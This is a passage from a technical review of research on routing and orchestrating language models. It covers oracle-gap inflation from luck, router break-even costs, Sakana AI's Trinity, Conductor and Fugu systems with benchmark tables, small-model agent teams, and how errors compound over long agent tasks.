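In both pools, a fixed rule that uses the best model for each dataset would have beaten every router. That rule benefits from hindsight, but its advantage suggests that the routers mainly recognise the type of question. They did poorly on the 410 test questions that at most three of the 20 small models answered correctly. The clustering router chose a correct model for 24.6 percent of these questions, and EmbedLLM, another leading router, did so for 23.2 percent. Both did better than random choice, which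 would succeed at most 15 percent of the time.

### Why raw oracle scores mislead

A 20-point gap between the best router and the oracle overstates how much a better router could gain, because part of the gap is luck, and the effect of luck grows as models are added to the pool. In the earlier example, three models guessing blindly on four-option questions gave the oracle a score of 58 percent. With 20 such models, its score rises to 99.7 percent (1 − 0.75²⁰), yet no router could score above 25 percent, because nothing in a question predicts which model will guess correctly.

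Li and colleagues' small-model pool shows signs of this problem. The oracle beat the best model by 38 points on GPQA, which has four options per question, but by only 9 points on AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and a blind guess almost never works. Some of the difference between these gaps may reflect real specialisation in science, but most of it probably doesn't.

Luck also matters on open-ended questions, because a model can succeed on one try and fail on the next. If three models each have a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly, the best possible router scores 50 percent on it, because it gets only one attempt. An oracle that takes one answer from each model and keeps any correct one gets three attempts, so it scores 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent.

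Teng-Ruei Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, separated the two effects by drawing 30 answers per problem on MATH-500. Llama-3.3-70B got 76.2 percent right, and two NVIDIA reasoning models, with 9 and 49 billion parameters, each got 96.1 percent. Because the reasoning models already solved almost every problem, choosing the best model for each one would have added only 1.27 points to the better of the two. Calling all three models and keeping any correct answer would have added another 0.59 points, but calling the 9-billion-parameter model three times gave practically the same result.

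Random variation can make models look like specialists. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) compared five versions of one vision-language model that differed only in the random seed used in training. An oracle choosing among them had an estimated advantage of 0.113 on the study's reliability measure, of which chance alone reproduced 0.096. In a control with real, predictable specialisation, a router recovered about half of the oracle's advantage.

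Still, Lu and colleagues found that most of the gap can remain after a check for random variation. On one benchmark with nine models, they relabelled each model as right or wrong on each question by the majority of ten answers, and 93 percent of the gap between the best router and the oracle remained. The check removes luck that changes from one try to the next, but not lucky guesses that repeat. For example, a model that always picks option C when it is uncertain will be right on some questions every time.

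### The Capability Frontier

In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much a perfect router would gain after correcting for luck. Most of them work at Martian, an AI routing company, so they have an interest in finding a large gain. They collected ten answers per question from 21 models on 16 benchmarks. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

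The ideal router knows each model's true success rate on every question and calls the best model once. Estimating its score from the highest success rate any model achieves over ten answers to a question tends to give too high a number, because the top-scoring model has often just been lucky. If 21 models each had a true success rate of 50 percent on a question, the highest rate observed among them would average about 79 percent.

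To correct for this, they computed the oracle's score using different numbers of answers per question. The inflated score falls as the number of answers rises, so they fitted a curve to the decline and used it to estimate the score with unlimited answers. As a check, they built a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and topic and each model's aptitude for that topic. They also tested both methods on artificial data. In their simulations, the decline didn't follow a simple, predictable curve until there were about 50 answers per question. They had only ten, so they had to use a more flexible curve.

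After correction, the ideal router averaged 88.8 percent, compared with 82.4 percent for the best single model on each benchmark. The paper reports this as a 54 percent cut in errors, but that figure averages the percentage cuts on 16 benchmarks, and those with few errors left push it up. On a set of Python exercises, for example, a rise from 97.4 to 99.5 percent counts as an 80 percent cut. The average error rate fell from 17.6 to 11.2 percent, a cut of about 36 percent. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests longer work at a computer's command line, the cut was 14 percent, although the study used one model for each whole task, and switching models between steps might do better.

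An ideal router could match the best single model's accuracy at 85 percent lower cost on average, because cheap models can handle most questions and the router would correctly identify which ones.

An ordinary oracle, which counts a question as correct if any model answers it correctly in one try, would have scored 91.7 percent on the same benchmarks. Nearly a third of its lead over the best single model was therefore unattainable by any router. The inflation was severe on BigCodeBench, where the best model scored 35.8 percent, the ideal router 49.1 percent and the ordinary oracle 66.7 percent.

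According to the paper's subtitle, benchmarks miss "82%" of model performance. This figure is a different measure, the average reduction in errors from calling all 21 models ten times each and having a free, perfect judge pick out a correct answer. The conclusion presents it as a result at matched cost, but by the paper's own figures, this method costs about 55 times as much as the best single model, excluding the judge.

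No existing router reaches either the 54 percent or the 85 percent, because a working router doesn't know the models' true success rates on a question it has never seen. Fowler and colleagues did not test a working router, and they describe the frontier as "not a deployment strategy".

### How much the question gives away

Two models can have different strengths that no router can exploit. Suppose one model overlooks the month-end clause in half of all leases, a second model overlooks it in the other half, and nothing in a lease's wording indicates which model will miss it. An oracle that always picks the correct model would get every lease right, while a router would get half of them right.

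In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) separate the oracle's gain from the gain available to an ideal router that has only the question, and both from what a trained router achieves. They tested eight small models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, on four benchmarks. The oracle was 9.7 to 30.7 points ahead of the best single model. The best router that used only the question recovered 7.5 to 14.4 percent of that gap, or 1.4 to 2.6 points.

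Their statistical intervals are wide because each benchmark has only 200 to 300 questions. After allowing for the number of routers tried, they could not rule out either a gain of zero or a gain of 12 points or more. However, Li and colleagues' much larger benchmark gives similar shares. Its best routers recovered about 17 percent of the gap with small models and 13 percent with larger ones. A router that recovered a similar share of the ordinary oracle's lead in Fowler and colleagues' data would gain roughly one point. *Routeability Before Routing*, another paper from November 2026, describes headroom as an upper limit that routers may not be able to learn to reach.

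Better router designs have made little difference. Lu and colleagues compared 21 methods on five benchmarks and found that the top five were within 0.22 points of each other on average. A method that looks up the most similar stored questions came second overall. The best router on each benchmark still scored 10 to 30 points below the oracle, which always picks a model that answers correctly if there is one. Lu and colleagues think routers mostly learn which models are strong in general, and so fail when only a usually weaker model is right. On their nine-model benchmark, questions that at most three models answered correctly made up 14 percent of the questions but accounted for 65 percent of the gap to the oracle.

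Expanding the training set from about 23,000 questions to 302,000, using larger embedding models and training those models too raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers part of a model's answer, which would make them more like cascades.

If general patterns are most of what a router can learn, a simple table may be enough. Lee tested this with 14 models, including frontier models, on 294 questions of seven types in Korean, English and Hindi. An answer counted only if the model got it right in two separate runs. The best single model got 245 right and missed 29 that at least one other model got right. Using the best model for each type of question recovered 21 of the 29, and choosing by language as well recovered two more, leaving six for a more sophisticated router to recover. The table Lee adopted gave up a few of the recovered answers for a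 lower price, getting 262 right for $3.33, compared with $7.69 for the best single model.

These numbers are probably too favourable. Lee had no fresh test questions, and each type of question came from a single dataset, so the table could partly reflect quirks of those datasets. Real users also don't label their questions by type, although recognising code or arithmetic should be easy.

### Promises that fail on new questions

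A router that does well in testing can still fall short in use. *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (Hu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) studies routers that may decline to answer. For example, an operator might promise that its router will answer at least 60 percent of questions and get at most 30 percent of those answers wrong. The operator tries many router settings on a test sample and deploys the cheapest one that meets both limits.

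In a test on recorded answers from 19 groups of tasks, 32 percent of the routers deployed this way missed their promised targets on new questions. The cause is the same selection effect that inflates oracle results. The cheapest setting that passes usually passes narrowly, and often by luck. The failing routers missed by about 3 percentage points on average, most commonly because they answered too few questions.

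Choosing the router on one sample and checking it on another reduced the failure rate only to 21 percent. Hu and colleagues cut it to 1.8 percent by requiring routers to beat both limits by a safety margin of 10 percentage points in testing. Some router still qualified in 86 percent of cases, down from 92 percent. Their own method, which also accounts for the statistical uncertainty of each router's results, reduced failures to 0.7 percent with nearly as many deployments. Both approaches lead to more expensive routers, which reduces the advertised saving.

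Training data takes another part. Lai, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Should Pay for Itself*, calculate how many questions a router must handle before it has paid for the model calls used to train it:

break-even point = cost of training calls / saving per question

Running 12 models on 10,000 training questions would cost $600 at an average of half a cent per call. If the router then saved a fifth of a cent per question compared with the best single model, it would break even after 300,000 questions.

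Lai and colleagues tested seven conventional routers on four benchmarks, requiring them to match the best single model's quality. The quickest router to break even took 11,500 questions on LLMRouterBench, but 11.6 million on a benchmark where routing saved very little. In 12 of the 28 pairings of router and benchmark, the router never paid for itself, because it couldn't match the best model's quality or couldn't do so for less money.

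Lai and colleagues' own router needs less training data because it runs only some of the models on each training question, choosing those that seem strong or that it has little data on. With 33 to 41 percent of the usual data, it matched or beat the other routers' quality and broke even after 5,300 questions on LLMRouterBench and 1.2 million in the hardest case. These figures include the cost of the model calls but not of training the router.

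A large company could pass most of these break-even points within days, while a small one might not reach them before the pool changes. Adding a model to a clustering router requires running that model on all the calibration questions, and a price change can make a different model the best value. Eight of the 14 list prices in Lee's pool came with conditions, such as introductory rates due to expire.

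## Models trained to direct other models

Like a router, an orchestrator chooses which models to use, but it also assigns each one a task and controls which models receive each other's output. Engineers can write such plans by hand, but Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, trains a model to produce them by rewarding plans that lead to correct answers. Its researchers published two methods, Trinity and the Conductor, in December 2025, and the company built its Fugu products on them.

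### Trinity picks a model and a role

*TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters as the coordinator and discards any text it writes. The coordinator reads the question and everything the other models have written so far, then computes a hidden state, the list of numbers that a language model normally uses to predict its next word. A small added layer, the head, turns the hidden state into one score for each model in the pool and one for each of three roles. These scores determine which model goes next and in what role.

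A thinker plans or criticises, a worker carries out a step, and a verifier either accepts the solution or requests a revision. The process stops when a verifier accepts or after five turns. For the lease question, a thinker might identify that the month-end clause changes the date, a worker might count the days and answer 31 May, and a verifier might check that date against both clauses.

Xu and colleagues train fewer than 20,000 parameters. About 10,000 are in the head, and the rest are singular values, which set how strongly a matrix inside the coordinator stretches its input in each direction. Training changes these strengths but not the directions.

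The only feedback is whether the final answer was right, which gives little information about any single parameter. Xu and colleagues therefore use an evolutionary search called sep-CMA-ES. Each round makes about 32 randomly altered copies of the parameters, tests each copy 16 times, and averages the best copies into a new starting point, with more weight on the better ones. A round takes about 500 complete runs, each with up to five calls to other models. With a total of 1,500 to 40,000 runs, sep-CMA-ES worked better than reinforcement learning, imitation or random search.

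The pool had seven members, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The other four were open models with 27 or 32 billion parameters, including one counted twice, with and without reasoning. This was a frontier pool in 2025. Over four benchmarks, Trinity made 21.9 percent fewer errors on average than the second-best method, a reduction that would lower an error rate of 20 percent to 15.6 percent. On three of the benchmarks, it came close to the oracle for the pool.

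In those tests each model could write at most 4,096 tokens per turn and used minimal reasoning. Trinity scored 61 percent on recent LiveCodeBench problems, and a mixture-of-agents with the same pool of models scored 39 percent. The single models got about 20,000 tokens each, to match Trinity's five turns, and still did worse. Trinity's best-known result, a record 86.2 percent on LiveCodeBench, comes from a separate test. Most of the increase from 61 percent probably comes from letting the worker models reason for longer in that test.

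### The Conductor writes the whole plan

Trinity's coordinator can only choose a model and a role. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write instructions as well. Its plans have the same three parts as Fugu-Ultra's: subtasks, workers and access lists. For one programming problem, it instructed one model to devise an efficient counting algorithm and a second model, with access to the first one's answer, to implement it in Python.

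The training method is GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The Conductor writes several plans for the same question, and the system runs them all. A plan earns 0 if the software can't read it, 0.5 if it runs but gives a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer is right. The method then compares each plan with the others for that question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

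Suppose four plans receive rewards of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.41, so the advantages are about 0.9, 0.9, −0.3 and −1.5. Training makes the first two plans more likely and the last one much less likely. If all four plans receive the same reward, their advantages are zero and they provide no training signal. The reward doesn't depend on cost, so a plan with five calls to GPT-5 receives the same reward as a plan with one call to a cheap model if both get the answer right.

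Training used 960 problems and ran for 200 rounds. Early on, the Conductor wrote sensible subtasks but rarely assigned a model to check the results. By the end, it used planners, asked worker models to show their reasoning, and added verification steps.

With the same workers as Trinity, the Conductor averaged 77.3 percent over seven benchmarks, compared with 74.8 for GPT-5, the best single model in the pool. The baseline is strict because Nielsen and colleagues used the highest score they could find for each model, from their own runs or public leaderboards. But a fixed rule that used Gemini 2.5 Pro for GPQA and BigCodeBench and GPT-5 for everything else would have averaged 75.8. About 40 percent of the Conductor's gain could therefore be achieved just by knowing the kind of question, as in the routing studies.

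The remaining gain is about 1.5 points. The largest lead over the best worker was on GPQA, at 2.7 points, or about five of 198 questions. The 2.5-point lead on AIME is less than one problem out of 30, although the score averages repeated runs. So a 7-billion-parameter model slightly outscores GPT-5 here, but it delegates much of the work to GPT-5.

### How plain Fugu learns to choose

Plain Fugu is a simplified Trinity. Sakana AI dropped the three roles, so the head only scores the workers, and the system sends the input to the chosen one. The system can do this almost immediately because the orchestrator doesn't have to write anything first.

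Training has two stages. In the first, Sakana AI runs every worker several times on each of a large set of questions with known answers, and averages each worker's results. It then turns the averages into target probabilities. If worker j has average score s(j), its target is

exp(s(j) / τ) / Σ exp(s(i) / τ)

where the sum runs over all the workers, and the temperature τ sets how sharply the targets favour the best one. Suppose three workers average 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. With a temperature of 0.1, the targets are about 73 percent, 27 percent and nearly zero. Training adjusts the head and some singular values until Fugu's own probabilities come close to these.

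The soft targets preserve the near tie between the first and second workers, whereas labelling only the first as correct would teach Fugu that the second was as bad a choice as the third. Averaging several runs also makes it less likely that a model will look like a specialist because of one lucky try.

The second stage uses whole tasks, which Sakana AI built from real sessions with coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. In these tasks, a model must read a code repository, edit files, run commands and respond to errors. Fugu picks a worker at every turn, and its only reward is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. Single-question tests don't reveal that some models plan well but handle tools badly.

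For this stage Sakana AI uses Trinity's evolutionary search. Each altered copy of the parameters is

θ + σ × D × z

where θ is the current set of parameters, σ is the overall step size, D scales each parameter separately and z is random noise. The first stage matters here because it puts θ in a good region, so the search only has to refine it. Sakana AI found this more stable than supervised training on the whole tasks.

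The resulting router can switch models during a task. On Terminal Bench, Fugu often alternated between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In one job, GPT-5.5 tried to merge two versions of a program and ran into a conflict. Fugu then switched to Opus, which rechecked the earlier work and found that neither version contained the right solution.

### Isolation and shared memory in Fugu-Ultra

Fugu-Ultra is a scaled-up Conductor, with the same rewards and five-step limit. It can also assign a step to itself. The main addition lets several workers use tools during one conversation.

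Within a workflow, a worker sees its own tool calls and whatever its access list allows, but not what the other workers did. Without this isolation, the other workers tend to repeat the approach of whichever worker touches the files first, and they add little. Sakana AI calls this orchestration collapse. It resembles error correlation, except that it happens because the workers read each other's work.

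Fully isolated workers would each have to find the same files again over a long conversation, so Fugu-Ultra lets workers see the tool calls from earlier workflows. Suppose a user asks for a bug fix and then, in a second message, for a test. Two workers investigate separately during the fix, but when the test request arrives, both can see everything that either of them found.

In one of Sakana AI's examples, Opus followed a difficult login bug deep into the server code without finding the cause. The orchestrator, Fugu-Ultra, then assigned the problem to GPT-5.5 for a fresh look, and GPT-5.5 found the fault in the client program. Opus used that finding to write the fix.

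A plan can fail if it leaves a needed result off an access list. *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of failure by scoring plans in a simulator, without running any workers. A planner receives a task already divided into ten to a thousand subtasks, assigns them to agents, and specifies which results each agent passes on. If the plan doesn't pass on a needed result, the simulator halves the quality of that input. A subtask's quality is roughly the geometric mean of its inputs' quality, so a step with two perfect inputs, one of which never arrives, drops to about 0.71.

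Ren and colleagues found that keeping the important information matters more than adding agents. The simulator's rules partly guarantee this, since they penalise every lost result. The simulator does seem to reflect a real problem, because pointing out missing transfers also improved actual runs in Claude Code. But the main check is weak, because the correlation between simulated and real scores across six models falls from 0.82 to 0.42 without one of them, a small model from ByteDance.

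Fugu-Ultra can also choose a different synthesizer for each question, whereas OpenRouter's Fusion uses the model the user called. On a trivia question about the computer game *Heroes of Might and Magic III*, it had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answer separately and a second copy of Gemini combine the answers. Each draft had a different mistake, but the combined answer was right. On an advanced geometry question, it made GPT-5.5 the synthesizer instead. Sakana AI argues that a fixed synthesizer limits a panel on tasks outside the synthesizer's expertise. That is plausible, but these examples are selected successes, and the main benchmark table doesn't include a panel of the same three models for comparison.

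### The June 2026 scores

The June version's workers included the frontier models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its scores are not evidence about cheaper models. The last column gives the highest score among these three.

| Benchmark | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Best named worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software bugs) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command line) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
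| LiveCodeBench (contest programs) | 93.2 | 92.9 | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (harder contests) | 90.8 | 87.8 | 88.4 (GPT-5.5) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) |
| CharXiv Reasoning (scientific charts) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 84.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| SciCode (scientific programs) | 58.7 | 60.1 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
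| τ³ Banking (customer service) | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 (GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8) |

Fugu-Ultra beat the best worker on seven of these nine benchmarks, though its lead on Humanity's Last Exam was only 0.2 points. Plain Fugu did better than Fugu-Ultra on SciCode and τ³ Banking. On two tests with long inputs, Fugu-Ultra finished about a point behind GPT-5.5, and plain Fugu did better than Fugu-Ultra on one of them.

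GPT-5.5 was the best single model, averaging 70.5 across all eleven benchmarks. Plain Fugu averaged 71.9, and Fugu-Ultra averaged 74.4. Choosing the best of the three workers for each benchmark in hindsight would have averaged 72.8. Plain Fugu's result is typical of a router, a little better than the best single model and a little worse than the hindsight choice. Fugu-Ultra beat the hindsight choice by about 1.5 points, a result similar to the Conductor's six months earlier with weaker workers.

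Plain Fugu scored a surprisingly low 59.0 on SWE-Bench Pro. That is close to GPT-5.5's 58.6, even though Fugu's pool included Opus 4.8, for which Anthropic reports 69.2. Always calling Opus would have scored about ten points higher, if Anthropic's result carries over to the simpler test software that Sakana AI used.

That caveat applies to most of the table. Sakana AI ran its own systems but took most of the workers' scores from their providers or from public leaderboards. On LiveCodeBench, it also fixed the test program, which had been rejecting some valid solutions because of how they read their input. The workers' scores there come from another company, Vals AI, which may not have made the same fix. On SciCode, Sakana AI updated several software packages for a similar reason and took the workers' scores from another outside leaderboard.

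These repairs are reasonable, but they could favour Fugu. On LiveCodeBench, plain Fugu led the best worker by 4.4 points. On LiveCodeBench Pro, for which Sakana AI ran the workers itself, plain Fugu was 0.6 points behind GPT-5.5. Some of the 4.4 points may well come from the test program, though the comparison doesn't prove this because the two benchmarks contain different problems. Fugu-Ultra's 2.4-point lead on LiveCodeBench Pro is probably the fairest estimate in the table of what it adds on contest programming.

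Results against stronger models outside the pool were mixed. Both Fugu models scored higher on GPQA than Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview. But on SWE-Bench Pro, where Fugu-Ultra had its widest lead on GPT-5.5, Fable 5 scored 80.0, more than six points ahead of Fugu-Ultra. *Fable平替登顶真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, pointed out this gap.

Sakana AI also tried longer, more unusual tasks. In one, each system wrote and repeatedly improved a program to recover the reading order of old Japanese letters, whose characters lie scattered across the page. Fugu-Ultra's program scored 0.78 and the best frontier model's scored 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match with an expert's reading. Plain Fugu's program scored only 0.47, although it could have called that frontier model as a worker. The test used just 25 letters, and the systems appear to have improved their programs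 on the same letters used for scoring, so the programs might do worse on new ones.

In another task, each model had one attempt at writing a program to solve a Rubik's Cube. Fugu-Ultra's program solved all 300 test cubes in an average of 19.72 moves. One frontier model's program solved them all in an average of 19.76, and the other two frontier models' programs crashed. The two working programs were practically equal, and one attempt per model is too few to estimate reliably how often a model's programs crash.

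### Versions 1.1 and 2.0

Sakana AI released version 1.1 of Fugu-Ultra in July. In *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu*, the company reports gains of up to 7.9 points over the first version and claims that the system beats Fable 5 on complex coding and reasoning without including it in its pool of models. The update also added newer frontier models, which the announcement doesn't name. Better models would raise the scores even if the orchestrator hadn't improved, so the 7.9 points don't measure better orchestration.

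According to Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026), version 2.0, released in September, "does not rely on individual proprietary frontier models" and uses "a swappable pool of open and specialized models". If the pool contains only open and specialised models and the system still matches frontier models, this would be the strongest evidence so far that orchestration can replace a frontier model.

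Sakana AI doesn't list the models in the pool, so its contents can't be checked, except that Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are not in it. *Sakana Fugu*, the company's product page, says that the models Fugu selects are a trade secret and are not shown to users. *Fugu Ultra v2*, a listing by the reseller OpenRouter, describes a "fixed pool of open and specialized models", but this wording is close to Sakana AI's own and probably comes from it.

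The claim could mean that the pool contains no proprietary frontier models, or that it contains some but the system doesn't depend on any particular one. The second seems more likely, because elsewhere in the same announcement Sakana AI refers to "the frontier models it orchestrates". The company also lists only three excluded models, which would be odd if the pool excluded all proprietary ones. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, are not listed.

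"Swappable" also needs some qualification, because customers can remove models from plain Fugu's pool but not from Fugu-Ultra's. Sakana AI says Fugu-Ultra relies on the full pool for its performance. This reliance is hard to reconcile with the idea that losing a model would barely matter, although the company could still retrain the system with a different pool.

Sakana AI says version 2.0 was best or joint best on five of eight benchmarks and in the top two on seven. One of the five is SWEFish, a private benchmark built from the company's own coding work. On Chartography, a test of reading data from images, version 2.0 scored 48.3, compared with 29.5 for Fable 5 and 27.3 for Claude Opus 5. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, it scored 74.3.

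The Chartography lead is far larger than any in the June table. This could be because the pool includes a specialist in images or because the system uses tools that the single models didn't have. Either would be useful to customers without showing that the system matches Fable 5 in general. The text of the announcement gives no scores for Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, the two strongest models it names as outside the pool, so the claim that the system matches them is based only on rankings.

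All of these scores come from Sakana AI. OpenRouter's figures are independent, but they measure the speed and reliability of the service rather than the quality of its answers. Shortly after the release, version 2.0 generated about seven tokens per second, and about one request in eight failed. It cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol in August. Customers also pay for the tokens the system uses internally.

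Fugu Max, released on the same day, is closer to a second-tier pool. It draws on Sakana AI's largest set of models, including many open ones such as NVIDIA's Nemotron family, and costs $2 and $6. Sakana AI compares it with similarly priced models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3, and says it scored highest on six of ten benchmarks. Against the most capable models, the company claims only to come "within striking distance" at a half to a sixth of the cost, which is more modest and easier to believe. Sakana AI keeps the full pool secret here too, so outsiders can't tell how much of the work the open models do.

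### Teams of small models

Academic studies with small open models are much easier to interpret because they list every model in the pool. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), Żywot, Chen and colleagues used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and did not train any of them to orchestrate. One model, the orchestrator, plans and hands out work to three sub-agents, which search the web, write and run code, or read files. The sub-agents can't communicate with each other. They record their results in a shared memory that only the orchestrator reads.

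Żywot and colleagues mainly compare a team built entirely from the 8-billion-parameter model with a single 32-billion-parameter model that has direct access to the same tools. They could switch written-out reasoning, which they call thinking, on or off for each part. GAIA consists of assistant tasks that need web searches and files, and MuSiQue consists of questions that require chaining several facts.

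| System, with thinking on for the main model | GAIA | GPQA | AIME | MuSiQue | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B alone, no tools | 8.5 | 50.0 | 36.7 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 8B with tools | 21.8 | 45.5 | 40.0 | 13.0 | 3.0 |
| 8B directing 8B sub-agents | 23.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 14.0 | 4.0 |
| 32B with tools | 23.0 | 60.1 | 45.0 | 15.0 | 6.5 |

The small team matched the larger model on GAIA, beat it by ten points on AIME and scored slightly lower on the other three benchmarks. That is a good result for a system built from a model a quarter of the size. The system was also about four times as fast.

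Teamwork explains little of the AIME result, however, because with thinking on, the orchestrator made no tool calls and worked on the problems by itself. When Żywot and colleagues removed the shared memory, its score fell from 55.0 to 36.7, the same as the 8B model's score alone. The gain on AIME therefore seems to come from having one model plan, take notes and return to the problem. The 32B model in the table did not have this structure and might have improved with it too.

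Żywot and colleagues conclude that the orchestrator's capacity matters more than that of the sub-agents. The part about sub-agents is well supported, at least on GAIA. With a thinking 8B orchestrator, the team scored 23.0 with either 1.7B or 8B sub-agents and 23.6 with 32B ones. Without thinking, the choice of sub-agents mattered more, and the team scored 7.9 with 1.7B sub-agents, 12.7 with 8B ones and 13.3 with 32B ones.

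Turning on thinking in the orchestrator made a large difference, raising the 8B team's score from 12.7 to 23.0, but using a larger orchestrator did not help. With thinking on everywhere and 8B sub-agents, the team scored 24.8 with an 8B orchestrator and 21.2 with a 32B one. That gap is only about six questions out of 165, too small to show that a larger orchestrator is worse, but it doesn't support the idea that a larger one is better. The quality of the planning seems to matter most.

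One failure, on a question about a line of dialogue from an online video, shows why. Without thinking, the orchestrator called a video analysis tool that didn't exist, got nothing back, and kept calling it until it ran out of turns after 15 tries. With thinking, it noticed that it had no such tool and found the line with one web search.

These results do not bring small models near the frontier. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 is not a frontier model. The 8B team scored 4 percent on a sample of Humanity's Last Exam, while Fugu-Ultra scored 50.0 percent on the full set without tools.

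*DynaFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a small orchestrator can help a good deal. Its main agent is Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and its sub-agents are copies of the same model without the additional training. The main agent writes a short program that specifies what each sub-agent does and what information it receives. The team first trained the main agent on about 2,300 plans from a stronger model that had led to correct answers, then on 712 of these that had no obvious flaws, such as telling a verifier which answer to expect.

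Before training, making the main agent delegate its work lowered its accuracy on five of six benchmarks. Training raised overall accuracy with delegation from 75.9 to 88.1 percent, almost 11 points above the best competing method that used the same model.

Most of that lead comes from HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several sources. Unlike the competing methods, DynaFlow could search the web for those facts. The untrained model, working alone with web search, scored 77.5 percent there, compared with 83.5 percent for DynaFlow and 48.0 percent for the best competitor overall.

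On the other 488 questions, in mathematics and science, DynaFlow got 439 right. Self-Refine, in which one model criticises and revises its own answer, got 435. Learning to write plans also made the main agent better at solving problems alone, raising its score from 397 to 428, and delegation added another 11 correct answers. On GPQA, delegation made the trained model slightly worse. It scored 84.8 percent with its team and 86.9 percent alone, while Self-Refine reached 88.4 percent with the untrained model.

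## Long tasks and the build-up of errors

An agent handling a tenant's move has to work out when the rent stops, write the notice, book a van and cancel the electricity, and most of these steps depend on earlier ones. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and the agent never repairs a mistake, it completes a task of n steps with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right therefore completes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time, and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

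Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to give the longest task that a model completes with probability s:

length = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99 percent accuracy on each step has even odds of completing a 69-step task, while a model with 99.9 percent accuracy has the same odds on a 693-step task. The two would score almost the same on a test of single questions, but the second can handle tasks ten times as long. A cheaper model that scores within a point of a frontier model on short questions may therefore be far behind it on long tasks.

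### A vote at every step

In theory, voting can close such a gap. Taking a majority vote of three independent samples at each step raises accuracy per step from 99 to 99.97 percent, and the chance of completing 100 steps from 37 to 97 percent. The task length at which the chance of success is 50 percent rises from 69 steps to about 2,300, with three times as many calls per step.

Voting has to happen at every step. Running the whole task three times and voting on the results costs the same, but each run is right only 37 percent of the time. The voted answer is then right 30 percent of the time if the failed runs all give the same answer, and about 45 percent if they all give different answers and the system breaks ties at random.

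The 97 percent figure also holds only if the system can separate the steps and compare the answers, and if the errors are independent. Dates are easy to compare, but two drafts of a letter to a landlord won't match word for word, and nobody may be able to tell whether the agent chose a good removal firm until moving day. If all three samples share just a tenth of their errors, the chance of completing 100 steps falls from 97 to 88 percent, and adding voters cannot raise it above about 90 percent.

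An early mistake is worse, because it goes into every later vote. If the agent starts from 13 May instead of 31 May, every later sample receives the wrong date, and they may all agree on a van for the wrong weekend. Hand-offs between models add another risk, since each model has only the information the others pass on. A model that receives the date, but not the tenant's request to avoid Saturdays, may well book a Saturday.

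### How errors build up in practice

Real agents sometimes recover from a mistake, which the simple formula leaves out. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined 1,122 runs that contained at least one mistake. The agent recovered and solved the task in 30.5 percent of them. In 38.5 percent, the agent never flagged the error while reasoning.

Reasoning and planning accounted for 46 percent of first mistakes but 35 percent of all mistakes, while actions accounted for 24 percent of first mistakes and 45 percent of all mistakes. A typical failure seems to start with a bad decision that leads to a series of bad actions, with about six mistakes per run in total. A composite system that votes only on actions would therefore often be correcting the results of a bad decision rather than the decision itself. The percentages are approximate because language models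 labelled the mistakes, although two independent judges agreed fairly well.

Error rates can also rise as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. That implies an average accuracy of about 95 percent per turn, well below its first-turn score.

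Part of the decline came from errors in the models' own earlier turns. The more wrong totals the researchers inserted into those turns, the lower the accuracy at turn 100. Larger models were just as vulnerable, including some with more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not vulnerable, even when every earlier total was wrong. Deleting the history helped models that did not reason.

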